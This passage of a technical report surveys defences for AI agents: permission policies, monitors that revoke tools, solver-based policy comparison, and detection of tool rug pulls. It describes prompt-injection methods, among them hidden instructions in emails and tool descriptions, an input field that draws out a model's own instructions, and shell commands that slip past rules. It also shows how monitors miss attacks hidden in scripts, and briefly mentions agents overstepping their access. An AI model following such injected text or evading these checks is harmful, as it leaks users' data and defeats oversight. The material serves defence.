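Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. The attacks in the table come from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which the data an agent reads contains hidden instructions. The other figures come from 214 ordinary tasks, which Ji and colleagues condensed into single requests.

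| Result | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks: one tool | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks: two tools | – | 18.3% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks: three or more tools | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Correct tool calls: one tool | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Correct tool calls: two tools | 79% | 37% | 71% |
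| Correct tool calls: three or more tools | 63% | 37% | 68% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second set of tests, where attacks through poisoned reference databases succeeded against IsolateGPT in up to 55% of cases. Performance dropped more when Ji and colleagues turned on SEAgent's memory component, which carries information from one request to the next. In that test, correct tool calls fell from 74% to 50% for tasks with two tools, but only from 73% to 68% on average over all tasks. They tested attacks between agents only in the case study. In their larger multi-agent test, they measured speed and task success without enforcing any policies.

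The zeros depend on Ji and colleagues' assumptions that the tools come from a trusted supplier, that agents overstep only when outside input prompts them to, and that the labels are correct. The labels don't change while the system runs, so a new version of the shop's ticket server would keep the old label even if its code did something different. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no policy.

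Changes to the labels and policies therefore need monitoring too. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks because the agent had first looked something up on Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also open a path for attackers. When a policy requires the user's approval for a call, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which approves the call and adds a permanent exception to the policy in one click, as "don't ask again" does in Claude Code.

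### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

Another approach is to take rights away when an agent is most likely to misuse them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses agents for which a trusted planner fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. A monitor then allows or denies each call, and it can withdraw tools while the agent is running.

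Dongol compares such an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't. An agent that is supposed to tell people when its user is free can therefore pass the test, even though it reveals private information.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the agent also has her account number and a tool that fetches web pages. Instructions hidden in the email could lead the model to send the number out in a web request. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email, the monitor will deny that request. More generally, Dongol proved, and checked by computer, that the agent is relatively secure if the monitor revokes every tool that hidden instructions could use, at or before the first untrusted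 read, and never restores any of them.

Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the agent looks up a secret may not be enough, because the agent may already have other private data in its memory. Restoring the tool later in the same run also removes the guarantee. A record of permission changes therefore has to show when each change happened relative to what the agent had read.

This protection can make an agent useless for some tasks. The shop's support agent has to read a customer's message before replying, so it could no longer send the reply itself. The definition of security doesn't reflect this loss, because the imaginary agent loses the same tool, so even a monitor that denied everything would meet the definition. A person could instead approve each message. Dongol shows that approving the next use of the email tool isn't enough, because a hidden instruction can make the agent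 use that approval to send a different message. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the replies may still learn something.

The proof assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single tool call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It also assumes the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along, which include the support agent and many agents in use today. For these agents, the theorem supports a sensible precaution but doesn't prove anything.

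### Grants no wider than the issuer's

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness of the same name whose code enforces the rule that delegated rights may only shrink. The harness is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also state and prove properties of their code. A person issues the first grant, and no agent can issue a grant to itself. When an agent starts another, the harness checks the new agent's grant against the parent's and refuses it if it is wider.

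At startup, L3M creates a token for each thing the agent's grant allows, such as access to one directory. Every operation on files, the network or other programs requires the matching token. The agent can write new tools, but each tool must declare which tokens it needs, and it runs under the grant the agent already has. The agent's abilities can grow while its permissions stay the same. L3M also keeps its tokens in a directory that the agent cannot read, so the agent couldn't save one in a shared folder as the billing agent did with the password.

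Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination, so L3M divides some tasks between separate parties. For example, a process that can read private data is not allowed to send data out. An agent can edit a build script, but only a person can approve it, and any later edit cancels the approval.

The proofs cover particular checks in the code and rely on some unproved assumptions. Eisenach and colleagues state that the build process prevents agents from forging tokens, but they have not proved this. The harness checks file paths as text, and while the agent is running it has to handle links that lead elsewhere. When someone widens an existing grant, the limit is the issuer's own permissions, which can exceed those of the agent's other ancestors. People can also change a grant by editing a file and committing it to the shared repository, and the proof that no agent exceeds the original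 grant doesn't cover these changes.

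## How to tell whether a change widens or narrows what is allowed

When someone edits the shop's permission rules, a reviewer can easily see which lines changed. It is harder to see which requests the support agent can now make that it couldn't make before. For this, it helps to think of a policy as a set that contains every request the policy allows. Comparing the set before an edit with the set after it gives one of four directions:

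| Does the new policy allow a request that the old one forbade? | Does it forbid a request that the old one allowed? | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| No | Yes | Narrower |
| Yes | No | Wider |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed |

A mixed change needs the same attention as a widening, because what it takes away doesn't make up for what it adds.

Since a harness can also pass a request to a person, a reviewer has to compare two sets: the requests that can run at all, with approval if necessary, and the requests that run without anyone's approval. The shop's five changes, taken in order, come out like this:

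| Change | Requests that can run at all | Requests that run without approval |
|---|---|---|
| A: email tool | Wider | Equivalent |
| B: new version of the ticket server | Equivalent on paper | Equivalent on paper |
| C: from asking to automatic | Roughly equivalent | Wider |
| D: logs go to a new address | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| E: database account loses the payment table | Narrower | Narrower |

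Change E narrows both sets because the effective set contains only what both the harness and the database allow. Change D leaves both sets unchanged but still weakens oversight, so a reviewer can't look only at direction.

### Why the text of an edit misleads

Developers usually review edits as added and deleted lines, but a deletion can widen a policy. For example, deleting a rule that denies access to the payment table may give the agent access to that table. An added allow rule changes nothing if another rule already covers the same requests.

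The length of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it widens access. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies for a message queue on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Both let anyone send a message on one condition. In the first policy, the message must come from a particular source. The second adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, which then restricts the source only if the request names one. Anyone can therefore write to the queue by sending a request that names no source.

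A careful rewrite can also change what a policy allows. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example in Cedar, a language for writing permission policies. In a photo-sharing app, one long rule lets users view photos they own and any public image. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The shorter rules are easier to read and look equivalent, but owners can no longer open their own private photos, because in Cedar a rule that forbids overrides every rule that permits.

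### Finding a request that only one policy allows

Testing sample requests would catch some of these mistakes, but a single wildcard can match more requests than anyone could list. Automated reasoning avoids the list. Software translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It then passes the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) writes the comparison as two such problems, which for an edit are:

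- new ∧ ¬old: is there a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't?
- old ∧ ¬new: is there a request that the old policy allows and the new one doesn't?

Suppose a rule lets the support agent email staff by allowing addresses that end in `@shop.example`. The shop opens a branch with addresses like `anna@north.shop.example`. An employee deletes the `@` from the rule so that it also covers the branch, and she forbids attachments as a precaution.

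    old:  allow send_email  if the recipient matches *@shop.example
          allow query       if the table is customers or orders

    new:  allow send_email  if the recipient matches *shop.example
          deny  send_email  if the message has an attachment
          allow query       if the table is customers or orders

The query rule is the same in both versions, so no query can solve either problem. For the first problem, the solver needs an email without an attachment to an address that ends in `shop.example` but not in `@shop.example`. It could return:

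    send_email, recipient = x@fakeshop.example, attachment = no

Anyone who registered that domain could receive the shop's emails. For the second problem, the solver could return an email to `anna@shop.example` with an attachment. The change is therefore mixed, although the employee deleted one character from a rule and added a restriction.

Somebody also has to tell the solver what an email address looks like. Otherwise it might return the bare text `shop.example`, which solves the first problem but doesn't help the reviewer. If the employee puts the `@` back and adds a second pattern, `*@*.shop.example`, the solver will still find new requests, but only to addresses at the shop's branches. She has to decide whether she meant to allow those.

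The proof by Harrison and colleagues doesn't rule out this comparison, because a solver compares two fixed policies and doesn't follow every sequence of commands. But the comparison leaves out authority, such as whatever the agent could obtain from the billing agent.

### Zelkova and Amazon's "no new access" check

Backes and colleagues built Zelkova, which makes this comparison for AWS policies. In their main example, one policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first allows. The second policy also lets students read files such as the class roster, and lets anyone who isn't a student read the answers. A hurried reader could mistake it for the stricter policy because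 only it contains a deny rule.

Zelkova returns one of four results (less permissive, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable), or "unknown" if it can't handle part of a policy or runs out of time. A cautious reviewer should treat "unknown" as a possible widening. Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS services were already calling it millions of times a day in 2018, in some cases whenever a customer changed a policy.

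Customers can also run a check for new access themselves. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check compares an edited policy with a reference, such as the existing version, and AWS charges for each check. In one AWS example, the existing policy lets people start and stop servers whose owner tag matches their user name. The edited policy omits the tag condition, so the check returns FAIL.

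PASS means that the edited policy allows nothing new, while FAIL means only that it "might" allow something new, in the wording of AWS's programming reference. A sample result from AWS identifies the statement that causes the failure but gives no example of a newly allowed request. The check detects only added access, so it would pass an edit that locked the support agent out of every table.

Cedar's analysis tools compare policies in both directions and report a result for each kind of action. When AWS ran them on the photo app, they rated the rewrite "Less Permissive" for both viewing and commenting. AWS has proved in Lean that the translation from Cedar into logic is correct, so if the tools report a difference, at least one request gets a different answer under the two policies.

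### Policy comparison for agents

Some agent software now includes such checks. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes and controls which files and network addresses they can reach. NVIDIA says its policy prover either proves that an agent's permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator or identifies a concrete action that exceeds it. A concrete action is more useful to a reviewer than a bare FAIL because she can judge it even if she can't read the policy.

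OpenShell also lets an agent ask for a wider policy. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a feature, off by default, that lets an agent propose a narrow new rule right after one of its network requests is refused. A developer then approves or rejects the rule. The agent includes its reasons, but NVIDIA treats the approval as applying to the rule itself.

A draft from May 2026 would let software approve some of these proposals. Its author, an OpenShell developer who goes by zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, has the prover compare the policy before and after each proposal and look for four kinds of new access:

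- The agent can reach internal addresses where cloud platforms hand out credentials.
- A program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect can reach a host for which the agent has a credential.
- A program can use a credential at a host where it couldn't before.
- A program that already uses a credential at a host can make a new type of request there, such as one that writes data.

If the prover finds none of these and the operator has turned on automatic approval, the rule takes effect in about a second. In a demonstration, an agent got permission to download a public file this way, while its proposal to write a file to GitHub waited for a person's approval. The prover doesn't grade its findings by severity. A rule can also widen what is allowed without producing a finding, as permission to download from a new site does.

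### Typed tools and a general shell

A comparison is more informative when the requests it compares are specific. "Query the order table" describes what will happen, but "run a shell command" could mean almost anything the programs on the machine can do.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, show the difference with a company that wants its agent to upload a status report to GitHub but never its inventory. The agent takes three steps:

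1. It uploads the report.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as before.

A monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second. Sistla and colleagues try to write such a policy in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's past actions. If the agent has typed tools, each with a defined purpose and labelled inputs, a call to the copy tool includes the source and destination. A rule can then block the agent from uploading any file it copied from the inventory in the past 24 hours.

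If the agent has only a shell tool, Dogwood records each command as a single string. The rule must quote the copy command word for word, so an agent that copies the file with a different command, such as `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, gets past it.

The same problem can make a comparison give the wrong direction for a change. Suppose the shop replaces an agent's shell with twenty typed tools. This probably greatly narrows what the agent can do to the shop's systems, but a reviewer would see twenty additions and one deletion, and a solver that treated each tool as a separate kind of request would classify the change as mixed. A script can get around a new rule that denies the shell's delete command, even though the rule looks like a narrowing. Installing a new program on the machine can widen what the shell can do without any edit to the policy.

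Tether tries to work out what each command does by running it in a throwaway copy of the file system, holding back its network requests and recording its calls to the operating system. It translates these calls and requests into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the command's effects. Otherwise it discards them. Tether also labels files by sensitivity and passes the labels on when data moves. After step 2 the report carries the inventory's label, so Tether refuses step 3.

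When rules refer to labels, the set of allowed requests depends on the state of the system. Sistla and colleagues rank one policy as at least as permissive as another only if, in every possible state, it allows every action the other allows. An employee who relabels the inventory from "sensitive" to "public" widens what the agent can do without changing a rule, so a reviewer has to compare the labels as well as the rules.

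Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents, alongside Claude Code's automatic mode with its default rules:

| | Tether | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, out of 344 | 100% | 91.6% |
| Harmless runs wrongly blocked, out of 1,590 | 4.7% | 9.7% |

Automatic mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects weren't visible from the command line. Tether got a perfect score, but it may do worse on new attacks because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by trying it on traces from the same benchmarks. They also left out runs with database queries or background processes, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet analyse. This omission matters for the support agent, which spends much of its time querying a database.

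### Direction is not size

A solver gives the same answer for permission to read one more help page as for permission to delete the customer database, because both widen what is allowed. Some researchers therefore count the requests a policy allows. Quacky, an open-source tool mentioned in *CloudSec* (2023), does this for AWS and Microsoft Azure policies.

By counting the requests a change newly allows, a reviewer can discover that a wildcard opened up far more than the two files its author had in mind. But the count is a poor measure of harm. A rule that lets an agent delete one database adds only one request, yet it can do more harm than a rule that adds a million by letting the agent read any of a million old log files.

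Small widenings can also add up. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before may approve ten reasonable steps that she would have refused as a single change. A fixed limit avoids this. Backes and colleagues describe a university that writes a separate policy stating that people may read course files only from the university's network. Zelkova can then check every new version against that policy, however many edits came before.

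### Dangerous combinations

All these comparisons treat requests one at a time, and Sistla and colleagues note that the checks in Cedar and OpenShell also analyze single actions. But the danger of a new tool often depends on what else the agent has. An email tool adds little risk to an agent that only reads the shop's public opening hours, while it is dangerous in one that reads both customers' records and messages from strangers. A prompt injection in one of those messages could make the agent email the records out.

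Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in his 2025 essay *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison advises against giving one agent all three, because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read.

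Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule later that year, in *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers cases where a stranger messages an agent and persuades it to issue a refund.

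Under either rule, what matters about a change is whether it supplies the missing part:

| The agent already has | Single changes that complete the set |
|---|---|
| Private data and strangers' text | An email tool; a tool that fetches web pages, since a web address can carry data; write access to a public folder |
| Private data and a way to send it out | Access to customers' tickets; a web search tool; a tool server that returns text written by outsiders |
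| Strangers' text and a way to send data out | A credential for the customer database; a token in a file the agent can read; real customers' addresses copied into a test table |

The last change in the table isn't a change to the agent's permissions. The others may look harmless to whoever approves them. For example, adding web search completes the set if the agent already has access to the database and email, even though web search sounds safer than database access. A reviewer therefore needs an up-to-date record of which parts each agent has.

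Two of the shop's changes break Meta's rule only when combined. The support agent already reads strangers' tickets and the customer database. Connecting the email tool (change A) gives it the third property, but the rule permits this as long as a person approves each email. Switching to automatic mode (change C) would have been allowed if the agent couldn't send anything. With both changes, the agent has all three properties and nobody approves its emails.

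Automatic mode missed 29 of 344 attacks in tests by Sistla and colleagues. That is a lot to accept when one leaked customer list can't be taken back, even though the shop could argue that the mode's classifier counts as supervision.

### Objections to combination rules

Many useful agents need all three parts. A support agent has to read customers' messages, look up their orders and reply. A coding agent with a shell, private code and web access has all three parts from the start, so the rule can't be used to tell which later changes are risky. Requiring a person's approval keeps such agents within Meta's rule, but people who approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them.

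The rules also depend on yes-or-no labels for things that come in degrees. For example, an email from a colleague seems less trustworthy if it quotes a customer. SEAgent's designers had the same trouble labelling Wikipedia.

Two properties can be enough for harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and can edit the shop's website could deface it even without access to private data. Willison objected when Meta's diagram marked this pair as safe, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, as the PocketOS agent did. Combination rules address one serious kind of failure, but an agent that satisfies them can still have far too much access.

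Counting properties per session leaves another gap if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. The agent could read a hidden instruction on Monday, save it as a note, and follow it on Tuesday in a session with access to private data. For the rule to work, the reviewer has to treat the saved notes as untrusted input.

Solvers can check some combinations automatically. In *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, from March 2026, the same OpenShell developer, zredlined (2026), proposed a prover that checked whether data could leave a sandbox. The prover paired the files an agent could read with the channels the agent could use to send data out. That proposal is closed, and the four kinds of access in the May draft mostly concern credentials. If an agent had no credential for a new website, a rule that let it post data there would match none of the four, so the rule would take effect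 without review when automatic approval was on. That rule would complete the trifecta for an agent that already reads private data and strangers' messages.

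## When a tool is still the same tool

A permission rule refers to a tool by name. A rule that lets the support agent call `get_ticket` allows whatever `get_ticket` does today, even if that has changed since the rule was written. A solver that compares two versions of the policy can't detect such a change, because the name is the same in both. That is why the new version of the ticket server (change B) counted as equivalent only "on paper".

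Approval of a tool should hold as long as whatever the decision depended on stays the same, which is mainly what the tool reads, what it changes and where it sends data. Suppose an employee approved a tool because it only looked up tickets. Her approval should still hold if the firm that runs the tool corrects a spelling mistake in the description, but not if the tool starts sending a copy of every ticket to an advertiser, even if its name and description haven't changed.

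Nobody can observe everything a tool might do, so people check things that are easier to compare. A version pin makes an installer fetch one exact release, such as 1.4.0, instead of the newest. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data almost certainly changes the hash, so a client can store the hash at approval and compare it with a new one later. A mismatch shows that the data changed, but not what changed or whether it matters.

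### Name, version, description and input format

A matching name is the weakest evidence that a tool is the same. According to the Model Context Protocol, tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the servers can have the same name too. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, describes an attacker who copies the name of a file-reading tool. The copy's description presents it as a secure replacement, but its code skips the check on which folders it may read. Checking names detects only a renamed tool, and a harmless rename looks like one removal and one addition.

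A version pin keeps unexpected releases of a package off the shop's own machines, but it also blocks security fixes until someone updates the pin. It has no effect on the ticket server, because the firm decides what runs on its own machines. An MCP tool definition has no version field, so the client can't record which release a definition came from.

A tool's description matters because the model reads it and may follow instructions in it. Beretta and colleagues show this with a tool called `daily_quote`, whose description tells the model to add a hidden 0.5% fee whenever it uses a separate payment tool. This works even if the agent never calls `daily_quote`. A client therefore needs to hash the definitions of all the tools it shows the model, including those the agent never uses.

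The software also needs to hash the whole definition. Besides the name and description, a definition can contain a display title, icons, input and output formats, and annotations, which are the server's own claims about how the tool behaves. *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project by jkelly-dev1, tested which fields a client has to include. When the hash covered only what the user saw in the approval dialog, it detected 1 of 8 changes. The software should also sort the fields before hashing them, or the same definition with its fields in a different order will trigger a false alarm.

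A seemingly trivial change to a tool's input format can lead an agent to send out more data. In another example from Beretta and colleagues, a tool that tidies up Python code has an extra input called `context`, whose description asks for the whole conversation. When they tested it with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the model filled in part of its own instructions, the available tools and details of the user's files. They warn that a field name such as `summary_of_environment_details` can have this effect even without a description. A hash of the input format would detect the new field, but a reviewer would still have to realise what the model is likely to put in it.

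### How a client finds out about a new definition

A hash check can work only on a definition that the client has fetched. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives the exact rule for the freshness hint that comes with each list. A client's copy is fresh while

now < time received + freshness period.

The server chooses the period. Once it has passed, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. A server can change its tools before the period ends.

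Suppose the client fetches the ticket server's tool list at 10:00 and can treat it as fresh for five minutes. The firm deploys a new version at 10:01. At 10:04 the model writes a call based on the old definition. The client sends the call because its copy still counts as fresh, and the server runs it with the new code. If the client had subscribed to change notices and received one at 10:01, it would have had to treat its copy as out of date.

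In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind these rules, McCaffrey (2026) notes that a malicious server could set a very long caching period, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint. Servers built with the official Python kit mark their lists as immediately out of date by default (Model Context Protocol, *Caching hints*), so a careful client can fetch the list whenever it needs it.

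Long tool lists come in pages that expire separately. If the tools change between two fetches, the client can get a mix of old and new definitions, so it should fetch the list again from the first page before hashing the whole list. The list may also depend on the caller's permissions, so a monitoring program that logs in with its own account could see different tools than the agent does.

Some developers want servers to publish a hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026) lists this proposal as still open on 1 May, and the July version of the tool definition has no field for a hash. Clients can already hash the definitions themselves, so a published hash would be most useful if it also covered the tool's code. However, a dishonest server operator could change the code and keep publishing the old hash.

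### Network address and code

A pinned address keeps the agent's requests going to the same web domain, but the code running there can still change. Since Model Context Protocol removed sessions in July 2026, any running copy of a server can answer any request. While the firm is updating the ticket server, one copy might supply the tool definitions and another, running different code, might carry out the call.

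If a tool runs on the shop's own machines, a hash of the installed files detects any change to them. The hash also has to cover the libraries the tool uses, which usually requires a lockfile, a list of the exact version and hash of each library. Even then, it misses changes to the databases, outside services and settings that the code depends on. If the tool runs on a remote server, the shop never receives the files, so it can't hash them.

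A code hash changes with every bug fix, so a team that investigates each new hash as a possible attack will spend most of its time on ordinary updates.

### Rug pulls and the postmark-mcp package

Beretta and colleagues define a rug pull as an attack in which someone silently alters a tool's description or behaviour after the user has approved it. They add that the client may not ask for approval again after such a change.

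A tool that was malicious from the start can do harm without changing later. If the employee approves one, her stored hash will match every day and falsely reassure her. An ordinary update changes the tool after approval, as a rug pull does, but without intent to deceive. It can still invalidate the approval, for example if the firm openly adds a feature that lets `get_ticket` delete old tickets. The employee can't use the hash to distinguish an update from a rug pull, because both change it.

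The postmark-mcp package shows how little a rug pull has to change. It was an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email-sending service, and its early releases worked as advertised. In September 2025, security researchers found that a newer release secretly blind-copied every email to an outside address.

The tool kept the same name and purpose, and it still sent the emails correctly. A hash of its definition would not have changed. Checking the publisher wouldn't have helped either, since the same publisher released both versions. The blind copies went out through Postmark's own service, so a network rule that allowed only Postmark would have let them through.

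The version number and the code did change. Users who had pinned an early release would have been protected until they moved the pin, and anyone who compared the two releases line by line could have found the extra address. But a user who routinely accepted each new release and stored its hash as the new baseline would have approved the version that stole her emails. She should have checked the same things whether or not the publisher planned this from the beginning.

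### Default values

Sometimes a tool call stays the same while its effect changes. Kim and Kang (2026) studied this in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* using GitHub's MCP server, which has a tool that creates a code repository. If a call gives only a name and omits the `private` field, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one.

GitHub made the newer version safer, but returning to the older one is risky. A model that reads the 1.4.0 definition can correctly leave the field out to create a private repository, but if the call reaches a copy of 1.3.0, the repository will be public. Kim and Kang tested this by running two copies of each version behind a program that distributed calls at random. Every time a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository. They recorded the requests locally and created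 no real repositories.

They found similar reversals on other servers:

| Server | Call | Older version | Newer version | Did the relevant definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 | Create a repository, `private` left out | Public | Private | Yes |
| Azure, 2.0.0-beta.31 and beta.32 | Create a cloud resource, network setting left out | Public network access on | Public network access off | Yes |
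| Git, 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 | An argument that looks like a Git option | Treats it as an option and creates a file | Refuses | No |
| DBHub, 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 | A database change in read-only mode | Makes the change | Refuses | No |

A definition hash could flag the GitHub and Azure changes if the client compared it with the version that ran the call, but not the Git and DBHub changes, because their definitions stayed identical. The newer Git and DBHub versions each fixed a security flaw, so a user who had pinned the older version would have kept the flaw.

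When a call has to wait for approval, the tool is more likely to change before the call runs. Kim and Kang had a model write a call to an invented tool, then changed the tool's default recipient while the call waited for permission. In all 12 such calls, the software kept the original arguments and the new default took effect. In Dongol's analysis, approving the exact text of a call protects against hidden instructions, but it doesn't help here because the text stays the same.

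Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the version whose definition the model read:

1. When the model writes a call, the harness records the definition and the exact version behind it.
2. The call runs on that version for as long as it is available.
3. Once that version has been fully retired, a replacement may run the call only if the record already named it and an analysis of its code shows that this particular call stays within what was approved.
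4. Just before the call takes effect, a final check confirms which version is about to run it.

If no permitted version is left, the model has to write a new call, which needs its own approval. To test this, Kim and Kang retired GitHub's version 1.4.0 while calls were waiting, leaving only 1.3.0. Three calls explicitly asked for a private repository, and three left the field out.

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls with the field left out completed | New approvals needed | Public repositories requested |
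|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original version may run a call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Any call may run on the other version | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

The code analysis depends on profiles that people write and review for each tool. Kim and Kang wrote four, which handled 29 of 32 releases without changes and passed the other three to a reviewer. The releases came from around known changes in behaviour, so the ratio may not apply to other updates. The remedy also needs a gateway that tracks which version is running on each machine. The shop can't add that to a server run by another company.

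An easier precaution is to have the model fill in security settings explicitly. This works for GitHub, where both versions apply an explicit `private` value, but not for Azure, where the older version ignores the network setting.

### Behaviour

The only direct way to check a tool's behaviour is to call it and look at the result. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that does this. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID generates valid test calls and stores the results. Later it repeats a secret random selection of them and compares the new results with the stored ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the results differ too much, it blocks the tool.

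Chen and colleagues also measured how published tools change over time. They chose 18 servers with reputable publishers, pinned exact versions and called only tools that read data. Two servers wouldn't start without access keys, which left 59 tools on 16 servers. The researchers repeated the same calls eleven times over 77 days. Every server reported the same version throughout, yet seven tools, or 12%, changed by more than their normal variation:

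- Three weather tools returned new weather data.
- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's documentation drifted gradually. Its answers differed from the originals by 0.10 after a day, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 1.00 after 55 days.
- Three tools changed the form of their error messages after Chen and colleagues reinstalled the same versions of their servers. The servers accept a range of versions of one library, and the reinstallation most likely fetched a different one.

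The raw count was ten. Chen and colleagues excluded two tools that never worked during the study and one whose answer changed because someone renamed a folder on the test machine. These exclusions seem fair.

Seven of 59 is still a poor estimate of how many tools become unsafe. A weather tool's forecasts should change over eleven weeks, and Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the changes. But ten of the tools they classed as stable had answered every test call with an error, so a change in what those tools normally do could have gone unnoticed. The study's main lesson is that pinning a tool's version doesn't keep its behaviour the same, because an outside service or an unpinned library can still change.

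To measure error rates, Chen and colleagues used 77 tools from four servers and replaced the servers with altered copies. The results below are for a version of ProbeID that looks for exact matches:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered tools accepted after 8 test calls | 15.4% |
| Altered tools accepted after 32 test calls | 0.6% |
| Altered tools accepted after 64 or more test calls | 0% |
| Genuine tools refused | 0% |
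| Altered tools accepted when no test call could reach the change | 100% |

The first three rows cover eight tools whose changes the test calls could reach, and the last row covers two whose changes they couldn't.

Changes that affect few inputs are harder to detect. If a change affects a share p of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of m random test calls reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With 32 calls, the chance is 81% for a change that affects one input in 20, but only 28% for one that affects one in 100. A checker that allows for ordinary noise does worse, because it doesn't reject a tool over a single mismatch. When Chen and colleagues altered the answers to one input in 20, 14 of 22 tools passed even the full set of test calls. They later designed a stricter rule that caught such changes when the test calls included an affected input, but it also rejected legitimate updates that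 changed a tool's answers.

ProbeID did less well on the 59 published tools. The exact-match version, applied afterwards to the last set of answers, would have refused only three of the seven tools that changed. It had only one test call for each of three others, which is too few to support a refusal.

An agent's results can also fail to show that an altered tool returned wrong answers. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks that relied on the altered servers. Without ProbeID, 93 of 1,476 checked calls returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID making up to 512 test calls per tool, 20 of 1,159 checked calls returned wrong values, affecting nine tasks. All 20 came from the two tools whose changes the test calls couldn't reach. The benchmark's own measure counted every task as a success, whether or not any calls had returned wrong values.

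ProbeID would probably have missed the change to postmark-mcp. The new version still sent each email and reported success, so its answers would have matched the old version's. Testing an email tool also means sending emails, which is safe only in a sandbox. A sandbox that recorded outgoing messages could have revealed the blind copy that the new version added, if the tool behaved the same way there.

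### How agents cope with updated tools

An update that is harmless in itself can still change what an agent does. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. They found that 54.6% of the tools in the servers' first versions had changed by the latest version, with 32.5% modified and 22.1% withdrawn. The servers' histories differ in length, so these percentages aren't monthly or yearly rates.

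To test how agents handle changes to their tools, Liu and colleagues had a language model edit the code of 123 servers in realistic ways, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description. The edits were meant to keep existing functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of edits. Another model scored how well they fulfilled each task on a scale from 1 to 10.

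| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The small Qwen model looks stable only because it did badly from the start. The three stronger models made about 35% more planning and reasoning errors on the edited servers, but they didn't choose the wrong tool or make invalid calls significantly more often. Checking only for failed calls would therefore have missed most of the problem.

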